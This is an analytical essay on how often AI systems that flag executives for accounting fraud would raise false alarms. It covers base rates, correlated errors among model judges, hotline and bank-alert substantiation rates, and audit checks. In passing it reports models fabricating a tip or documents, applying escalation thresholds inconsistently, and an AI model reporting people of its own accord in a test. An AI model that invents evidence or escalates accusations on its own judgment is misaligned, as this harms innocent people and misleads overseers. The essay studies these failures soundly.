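Even a low false-alarm rate per review can flag many innocent people over a year. Suppose a system reviews 1,000 officers, 20 of them guilty, on each of 250 working days, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per review. If the errors are independent, an innocent officer has a 78% chance (0.999^250) of going the whole year without an alarm. The system would flag the remaining 22% of innocent officers, or about 217 people. Even if it also flagged all 20 guilty officers, only about 8% of those flagged would be guilty. At the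 rate estimated earlier, about eight more officers would join a fraud during the year, and catching all of them too would raise that share only to 11%.

If the system catches 90% of guilty officers at each review, on the first day it flags 18 of the 20 guilty officers and about one innocent one, so 95% of its alarms are right. After a few days it has found almost all of the original 20. From then on, a new guilty officer appears about once every 31 working days, while a false alarm still occurs about once a day, so only about 3% of new alarms are right. A company that set its escalation policy from a one-day trial would trust the later alarms far too much.

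If half of the officers flagged over the year are to be guilty, the system can flag only about 20 innocent ones. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 12,000 per review. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 36,000 independent reviews of innocent officers without a single alarm.

The system could also carry its odds over from one review to the next instead of resetting to 2% every morning. As with quarterly reviews, the base rate is much lower among officers it has already cleared, so a new alarm would need strong new evidence.

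The figure of 217 depends on the errors being independent from day to day, and they may not be. If an unusual lease triggers a false alarm, it will probably trigger one every day until someone explains the lease. In the extreme case, where each innocent officer sets off the alarm either every day or never, the system flags one innocent officer 250 times in the year and no others.

This affects whether repeated alarms can serve as confirmation. If the errors are independent, requiring the system to flag an officer on two different days before escalating would cut the number of innocent officers reported from 217 to about 26, and 43% of all officers reported would be guilty. If the system repeats the same errors, the rule wouldn't help the officer with the unusual lease.

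### Does a second opinion help?

Checking every alarm a second time seems like an easy way to reach a higher threshold. At a 2% base rate, one alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of guilt to 15.5%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the officer, the combined ratio of 81 raises the probability to 62%. In the opening example, the second check would again flag about 16 of the 18 guilty officers but only about 10 of the 98 innocent ones.

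If the second check always repeats the first one's errors, it flags all 98 innocent officers again, and the probability stays at 15.5%. Between those extremes, the result depends on how strongly the two checkers' errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. For two checkers with the same false-alarm rate *f*, and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, it becomes

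chance that both flag an innocent officer = *f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

With a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that both flag an innocent officer is 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if their errors are identical. Replacing *f* with the sensitivity in the same formula gives the chance that both flag a guilty officer.

AI models' errors are strongly correlated, even when different companies built the models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one short text follows from another, and found an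 average error correlation of 0.39. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

If the errors of two fraud detectors were correlated to the same degree, among both guilty and innocent officers, two alarms would mean the following at a 2% base rate:

| Correlation between errors | Where a correlation like this comes from | Probability of guilt after two alarms |
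|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent checks | 62% |
| 0.2 | Human forecasters | 38% |
| 0.39 | Nine models (Kohli) | 28% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 23% |
| 0.77 | Three models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 18% |
| 1 | A check that repeats every error | 15.5% |

None of these studies tested models on fraud, so the table is only a guide. It does suggest that a second leading model is worth much less than the 62% implies.

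Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators were more independent, with equivalent figures between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

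A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing a model from another developer offers limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation without consistently reducing the number of false claims that both models accepted.

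Hossain and colleagues got more independent errors by mixing leading models with weaker ones that anyone can download. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a weaker one's was only 0.07, but the weaker models were right just 66% of the time. If a detector that weak confirmed the first alarm, the probability of guilt would be about 22%. That is almost the same as after confirmation by a second leading model, because the greater independence roughly offsets the lower accuracy.

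Running the same model again is an even easier check. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, then repeated the questions with changes such as different wording or irrelevant details. About 93% of the correct answers stayed largely the same, but so did 60% of the wrong ones. When an answer stays the same, the odds that it is right therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.5. If fraud alarms behaved the same way, passing this test would raise the probability of guilt from 15.5% to 22%.

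Reruns may be less useful on hard questions and with models that reason at length. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected repeated answers to difficult science questions and found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4.1 is now old, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that, in all ten comparisons, switching on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to match.

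A company can detect some of the errors that two models share without knowing who is guilty. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite separately. For example, a company could ask whether a sale belongs in this quarter, and separately whether it belongs in a different one. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. The method can't detect an error when both models consistently choose the wrong side. Among the models' text answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted.

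### Checking something new

A second checker that reads the same folder has the same information as the first and reasons in some of the same ways. If a missing side agreement makes an honest sale look fictitious, any careful reader of that folder, including a human, may reach the same wrong conclusion. Benchmark questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so correlations from benchmarks could understate this problem.

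It is usually better to look for evidence the first check didn't use. Suppose the alarm concerns goods that may never have shipped, and someone asks the carrier. If the carrier has no record of the shipment for 80% of guilty officers and 1% of innocent ones, a missing record has a likelihood ratio of 80. It raises the probability of guilt from 15.5% after the first alarm to about 94%. If the carrier has a record, the probability falls to about 4%. These error rates are invented, but one call to the carrier could plausibly provide more evidence than a panel of models rereading the invoice.

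The reviewer should also look at the records before reading the AI system's accusation. Otherwise, they may look for reasons to agree with it, and the second opinion will no longer be independent.

### Documents that seem to prove guilt

A critic could say that this arithmetic applies only to weak statistical signals, while an AI system that reads internal records may find much stronger evidence. Suppose it finds an email in which the finance chief tells staff to invent invoices and backdate contracts. If 30% of guilty officers have such a document in their files and only 1 in 10,000 innocent officers do, its likelihood ratio is 3,000. The probability of guilt is then 98% at a 2% base rate and 94% at 0.5%. The fourfold difference in the base rate hardly matters, since both results are above a 90% threshold.

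The critic is right about the arithmetic, and this is a good reason not to dismiss every AI accusation by pointing to base rates. But the ratio of 3,000 depends on the claim that only 1 in 10,000 innocent officers have such a document. If an officer's files hold 50,000 documents, that means only one misleading document in 500 million. The conclusion changes quickly if innocent files contain them more often:

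| Innocent officers with such a document | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt at a 2% base rate | Probability of guilt at a 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 98% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 86% | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 38% | 13% |

An innocent officer's files could contain a damning document for several reasons:

- The system may lack context. The invoices could be replacements for ones lost in a software failure, with the explanation in a phone call or a folder that the system can't open.
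- The document may be a draft that nobody acted on, such as a proposal that the finance chief rejected the next day.
- It may belong to a test. Companies write fictional frauds to train staff and to check their own controls, and AI developers write them to test models.
- Someone may have planted it, for example an employee with a grudge or a guilty colleague who wants to shift the blame.

These chances add up, so the most common innocent explanation largely determines how strong the evidence is. For example, a DNA match might happen by coincidence only once in a billion, but if the laboratory mixes up samples once in every 1,000 tests, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000. Similarly, if one innocent officer in 500 has a training exercise that looks like the finance chief's email, it makes little difference that an innocent person would almost never write such a message in earnest.

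Planted evidence is especially hard to account for because the escalation policy can make it more common. Once employees know that a certain kind of email will trigger a report to the audit committee, they can easily get a rival investigated by forging one. A false-alarm rate measured before the company introduced the system wouldn't include these forgeries. The proposal for AI whistleblowing in *Whistleblowing and the machine* includes verification and protection against false reports and deliberate manipulation.

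The model can also misread a document or make one up, as it made up the tip in Philadelphia. If it did this in 1 of every 1,000 reviews of innocent officers, no document it reported could have a likelihood ratio above 1,000, however damning the text. A person can easily catch this error by opening the file and checking that it says what the model claims. Finding out whether the email is genuine takes longer, but the mail server's logs may show who sent it and when. A document this strong therefore justifies an immediate check at almost any plausible base rate, and it justifies an accusation once someone has ruled out the common innocent explanations.

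### Getting a model to apply the threshold

A model instructed to "escalate only above 90%" won't necessarily do so. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied a different kind of escalation, in which a model that is unsure of its own decision hands it to a person. Eight models predicted outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and the researchers told them how accurate a simple forecasting rule was in each type of case. The researchers estimated how high that accuracy had to be before a model would act on its own prediction at least half the time.

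This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning the fitted trend never reached the point where they would usually act alone. Neither size nor model family predicted the differences. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore change its escalation policy without intending to.

Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of asking for help raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and letting it reason for longer as well raised the share to 87%. For a small Qwen model, stating the penalties made little difference unless it also reasoned at length. Training the Qwen model to calculate the expected penalty step by step made its choices almost perfect, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But when the researchers stopped giving it the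 accuracy figure it needed for the calculation, the model made up its own estimates, and its score fell to about 84%.

Company records don't give the probability that a finance chief is guilty, so a model has to estimate it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error in a model's probabilities has the same effect as moving the threshold. If a model overstates the probability of guilt by 15 percentage points, a 90% threshold works like a 75% threshold. A 75% threshold is right only if a wrong escalation does three times as much harm as a right one prevents, rather than the nine times that would justify a 90% threshold.

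In a safer design, the model lists its evidence and estimates how likely each piece would be if the officer were innocent, and ordinary software combines those estimates with the base rate and applies the threshold. The estimates can still be wrong, but the company can see which estimate most affected the decision, correct it, and change the threshold without retraining the model.

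## Checking the alarms against hotlines and bank monitoring

The probabilities and harms used to set a threshold are estimates, so a company should check them against what investigators find once the system is running. To do this, it needs to log every alarm, including the probability the system gave, the documents it relied on, the model and instructions in use, the outcome, and the harm the investigation did to the company and the officer. The log should include alarms that someone dismissed quickly, because leaving them out would make the system look more accurate than it is.

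Suppose investigators substantiate 3 of the first 40 alarms, meaning that they find enough evidence to conclude that the misconduct happened. That is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 20.4%. If the threshold was 50%, each alarm should have had at least an even chance of being right, and 3 or fewer correct alarms would have a probability of at most about 1 in 100 million. Either the system's estimates of guilt are too high or the investigators are missing most of the guilty. If the threshold was 10%, the result is unsurprising, since 40 alarms with a 10% chance each would produce 3 or fewer correct ones 42% of the time.

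That doesn't show that the system is applying a 10% threshold correctly, because an average over all 40 alarms can hide the borderline cases. If all three substantiated alarms were among the ten the system rated most likely, then by the rule of three the share of correct alarms among the other 30 is probably below 10%, which suggests that the system overrates weaker evidence. The company can also add up the probabilities the system gave. If they total 24 and investigators substantiate 3 alarms, the system is badly overconfident, whatever the threshold.

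A longer record narrows the range. If 30 of 400 alarms were substantiated, the interval would run from about 5% to 10.5%. But a company with ten senior officers should never see 400 alarms about them, so a useful record would have to pool alarms from many companies that run the same model with the same instructions.

### Checking officers without an alarm

A log of alarms doesn't include the guilty officers the system missed. In the opening example, two of the 884 officers without an alarm are guilty. If investigators checked a random 100 of the 884 and found nothing, up to 3% of the 884, or about 26 officers, could still be guilty. With 26 missed, the system would have caught 18 of 44 guilty officers, a sensitivity of about 41% instead of 90%.

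Investigators can learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the cases just below the threshold. For example, they might check 50 of the 100 officers closest to it and 50 of the other 784. Each guilty officer they find near the threshold then represents an estimated two in that group, and each one they find among the rest represents about 16. If the threshold is 10% and clearly more than 10% of the officers just below it are guilty, the system is missing cases it should report.

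Fully investigating an officer nobody suspects would itself do harm. A company can instead check transactions, as auditors already do, by tracing a few of the officer's largest sales to shipping records and bank receipts. It should announce beforehand that it picks some officers at random, so that a check doesn't amount to an accusation. These lighter checks will miss some frauds, which makes the system's sensitivity look better than it is.

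### How often hotline reports hold up

Companies already have long records of accusations from another source, the hotlines employees use to report misconduct. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations on which it reached a conclusion, down from 46% in 2024. Rates for the middle 80% of organisations ranged from 8% to 83%, so there is no standard rate for judging an AI system.

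For reports about accounting, auditing and financial reporting, the pooled rate was 46%, down from 61% a year earlier. The mix of companies and cases may have changed, or the standard that investigators applied. Employees are unlikely to have become that much worse at recognising bad accounting in one year.

These figures cover everyone from shop assistants to executives. Older Pentagon figures, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, cover only senior officials. In six months there were 410 complaints of misconduct and 90 investigations. Twenty of these concerned Air Force leaders, and investigators substantiated eight, or 40%, the highest rate of any service. At that rate, the 90 investigations would have produced 36 substantiated cases, about 9% of the number of complaints. The 9% is rough because some investigations probably began with earlier complaints. But a company that counts only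 the alarms it chose to investigate could report a rate several times higher than one that counts them all.

Tips also uncover more fraud than any other method. In ACFE's 2026 survey of cases that fraud examiners had investigated, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data uncovered 3%, but it found frauds sooner, after a median of 7 months compared with 12 for tips. The percentages are shares of the frauds that were caught, so they don't show how many tips or automated alerts were wrong. The 3% may be low partly because many organisations have no automated monitoring.

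The number of internal reports is a poor measure of misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Management may have fixed problems early because employees spoke up, or well-run companies may have both more reports and less trouble. Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, so the finding offers little evidence about false accusations of accounting fraud.

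### Why a tip can beat the base rate

An accountant who reports the finance chief has usually seen something specific, such as an instruction to change a date on a contract. Such a report is therefore more likely to be right than a random accusation, which would be right 2% of the time at a 2% base rate. Suppose employees report 5 of the 20 guilty officers in the opening example and 6 of the 980 innocent ones. Then 5 of the 11 reports are right, or 45%. The likelihood ratio is about 41, even though employees reported only a quarter of the guilty officers.

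Employees who speak up also risk losing a promotion or a job. Someone with only a vague suspicion will therefore usually keep quiet, which prevents many false alarms. The same risk deters people who have good evidence, so it lowers sensitivity too.

NAVEX's figures fit this explanation. The median organisation substantiated 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones, and people who give their names take the greater risk. However, investigators can also question a reporter who gives a name, which makes a true report easier to prove. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up.

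Welch, writing in Security Magazine about the same kind of hotline data, found that second-hand reports were 47.7% more likely to be substantiated than first-hand ones, which complicates the idea that tipsters are right because they saw the misconduct themselves. The difference is possibly because many first-hand reports are about how a manager treated the reporter, where it is one person's word against another's. Stubben and Welch also note that an underperforming employee who expects to be fired might file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection as a whistleblower.

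### How few bank alerts lead anywhere

Banks use software to monitor every customer's payments for signs of money laundering. Staff review the software's alerts and send the government suspicious activity reports on those that still look suspicious. The best figures for the whole process date from 2017. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, found that 19 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed over 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, the median share of reports that drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement was 4%. If that share held across all 19 banks, 1,000 alerts would lead to 40 reports and one or two inquiries.

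The banks wanted looser rules, so they had an interest in showing that most reports go unused. An inquiry to the bank is also a poor test of whether a report was right, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. FinCEN is the US Treasury agency that collects the reports, and its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts nearly 64 million searches of its data that year.

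Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. In fiscal 2025, courts also convicted 2,795 people whom the FBI had investigated and who were tied to such reports or to routine reports of large cash payments. That is one conviction for about every 1,700 suspicious activity reports. This ratio doesn't measure the reports' precision, because one person can appear in many reports, other agencies bring cases too, and convictions often come years later. Even if the true number of guilty people were a hundred times higher, there would still be only one for every 17 reports.

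The government prefers to cite a more favorable figure from the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, which reports that nearly 80% of its criminal investigations had a main subject who appeared in a suspicious activity report. Like the 84% of fraudsters who showed a red flag, this is a share of the people investigated, not of the people reported. A bank may also have filed its report after learning of the investigation. Only 11.7% of the agency's investigations began with a bank filing of any kind.

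The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes these reporting rules, attributes the whole 11.7% to suspicious activity reports and adds another 9.2% for cash reports. According to FinCEN, the 9.2% is a share of the 11.7%, and suspicious activity reports make up 89.3% of it. Suspicious activity reports therefore started about 10.4% of investigations, and cash reports about 1.1%. The institute is right that the share of investigations that began with a report is hard to interpret without more context, such as how many reports led to nothing.

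In Germany, the number of suspicion reports rose without producing more leads. Boffa (2026) writes in *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* that filings rose 41% to 374,693 in 2025, while the number of analyses that the country's financial intelligence unit passed to law enforcement fell sharply. According to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, prosecutors sent the unit 41,743 notices about what had happened to earlier reports. Of these, 1,669 (4%) concerned judgments, penalty orders and similar outcomes.

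### How penalties for silence produce false alarms

US law punishes banks that fail to report suspicious activity. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties on three businesses, including TD Bank, for breaches of the law that requires these reports and other controls. A bank that reports an innocent customer incurs little cost beyond the paperwork.

Suppose a report costs $1,000 to prepare, and failing to report a real crime costs the bank $1 million on average. Both figures are invented. The bank saves money by filing whenever

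*p* × $1,000,000 > $1,000

which means whenever the probability of a crime is above 0.1%. The harm to an innocent customer, who may lose an account, doesn't appear in this calculation. If a wrong report did $20,000 of harm to the customer and a right one prevented $100,000 of harm to others, filing would be worthwhile for everyone together only above 17.5%. The bank would still report all the cases between 0.1% and 17.5%.

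Examiners add to the pressure. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told the US Senate on behalf of the banks in 2018 that examiners judged them on countable measures, such as the number of alerts and reports. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes a similar problem, in which reviewers judge a report's quality by how clearly the bank wrote it and not by whether it helped an investigation. Banks therefore get little of the feedback they need to set a better threshold.

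Extra reports also make the good ones less useful. Suppose an agency has time to check 100 reports a year and receives 100, of which 60 are right. Reporters then lower their threshold and send another 900, of which 2% are right. If the agency can't tell which reports are stronger and checks 100 at random, it finds about 8 real cases instead of 60.

Over-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) used suspicious activity reports and two kinds of complaint as substitutes for corporate crime rates, which the US government doesn't measure. All three had risen over the previous decade. More crime would explain the increases, but the rise in suspicious activity reports could also come from banks reporting more for fear of penalties.

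A law that punished companies only when their AI systems failed to report fraud would create the same incentive. Developers could easily comply by lowering the threshold for an alarm, and most of the harm would fall on innocent officers. If companies were instead liable only for false accusations, their systems would not report officers who were probably guilty.

### Which channel an AI report resembles

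Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, a compliance writer's response to Claude Opus 4's test behaviour, asks whether a report from an AI system is like an employee's report or more like an alert from fraud-monitoring software. It has features of both:

| | Employee's tip | Bank alert | AI escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | What one person happens to see | Every customer's payments | Every file the system can open |
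| Cost of speaking up | Possible retaliation | None for the software | None for the system |
| Evidence | Often specific, and may include conversations | A pattern in payments | Often specific, but only from the records |

The likely number of false alarms depends mostly on the first two rows, where an AI system resembles bank monitoring. The system examines thousands of innocent people, and no fear of retaliation filters out its weak suspicions. The audit committee therefore shouldn't assume that its reports are right 44% of the time, as hotline reports are. The system could still be more accurate than bank software, since a model that reads contracts can cite evidence that payment patterns don't contain. Until the system has its own track record, the committee should treat its reports as alerts that someone needs to check.

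If the documents the report cites prove genuine and accurate, the committee can judge them as if an auditor had found them, and it no longer matters much who raised the alarm. A report that cites nothing a person can open should go no further.

Whoever checks an alarm shouldn't report to the accused officer. PwC's *Overseeing internal investigations* (2025) says that the audit committee usually oversees an investigation that could involve executive management, and that some boards form a special committee if audit committee members have conflicts of interest. The committee should have its own copy of the report and the files it cites, because an accused finance chief may be able to have the originals deleted.

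A tip and an AI alarm can be stronger evidence together than either is alone. If the employee knew nothing of the alarm and relied on different evidence, the likelihood ratios of 41 and 9 multiply to about 369, which raises a 2% probability of guilt to 88%. If the employee reported the officer only after hearing about the alarm, the tip may add almost nothing.

### How the record can mislead

An officer may be guilty even if an alarm is unsubstantiated, because the evidence may be gone or the investigation may have been poor. In an experiment described in ProMarket, Soltes used credible anonymous complaints to test the hotlines of a random sample of 250 large and mid-sized US companies. Some lacked an effective hotline or didn't investigate promptly. NAVEX excludes cases with insufficient information from its substantiation rate. If an organisation substantiated 44 reports, rejected 56 and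 lacked the information to decide 30, its published rate would be 44%, but it would have substantiated only 34% of all its reports.

Investigators can also substantiate a false accusation. If they confirm a share *c* of the guilty cases and wrongly confirm a share *w* of the innocent ones, the earlier formula for estimating a base rate from the share flagged becomes

true precision = (share substantiated − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

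Investigators substantiated 3 of the 40 alarms, or 7.5%. If they confirm 60% of guilty cases and never confirm an innocent one, the true precision is 12.5%, or five guilty officers. If they also wrongly confirm 5% of innocent cases, it is about 4.5%, or about two guilty officers. The substantiated rate could therefore understate or overstate the system's precision.

Even after an accurate investigation, people can disagree about whether an alarm was correct. According to HR Acuity's *Sex scandals, accounting fraud, it’s all showing up on the corporate hotline*, an anonymous tip at the chemicals company Chemours led to an investigation of its accounts. The company found that top executives had shifted cash flows at the end of the year to reach targets that determined their bonuses, and the chief executive and finance chief resigned. But the company said its review had found no material misstatements.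 The tip had correctly pointed to serious misconduct, but an alarm alleging materially false accounts would count as wrong. The log should record what the system alleged before the investigation starts, so that nobody can later change the allegation to match the findings.

Investigators may also defer to the alarm, especially if they believe the system is usually right. Their findings then make the system look more accurate, which encourages more deference. To check for this, a company can mix flagged cases with others, as in a test before deployment, without telling investigators which ones the system flagged. If these investigators substantiate far fewer of the flagged cases than colleagues who had the same documents but also saw the alarm, the alarm is probably influencing the findings.

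Finally, officers may change their behaviour once they know that a system reads their files. Some may decide not to commit fraud, and others may arrange it by phone. The alarms alone can't distinguish the two. This table changes the opening example in each way:

| | Guilty officers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Guilty officers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before officers know | 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 2 |
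| Half the guilty are deterred | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 1 |
| Half of those it caught now evade it | 20 | 9 | 98 | 8.4% | 11 |

Precision falls by almost the same amount whether the system is preventing fraud or failing to detect it. Someone who looked only at the alarms might raise the threshold in both cases, although in the second the system is already missing more than half of the guilty officers. Checking officers without an alarm would help distinguish the two cases. A thorough check of 300 of them would probably find no guilty officers if fraud had fallen, and about four if it had moved to where the system can't detect it.
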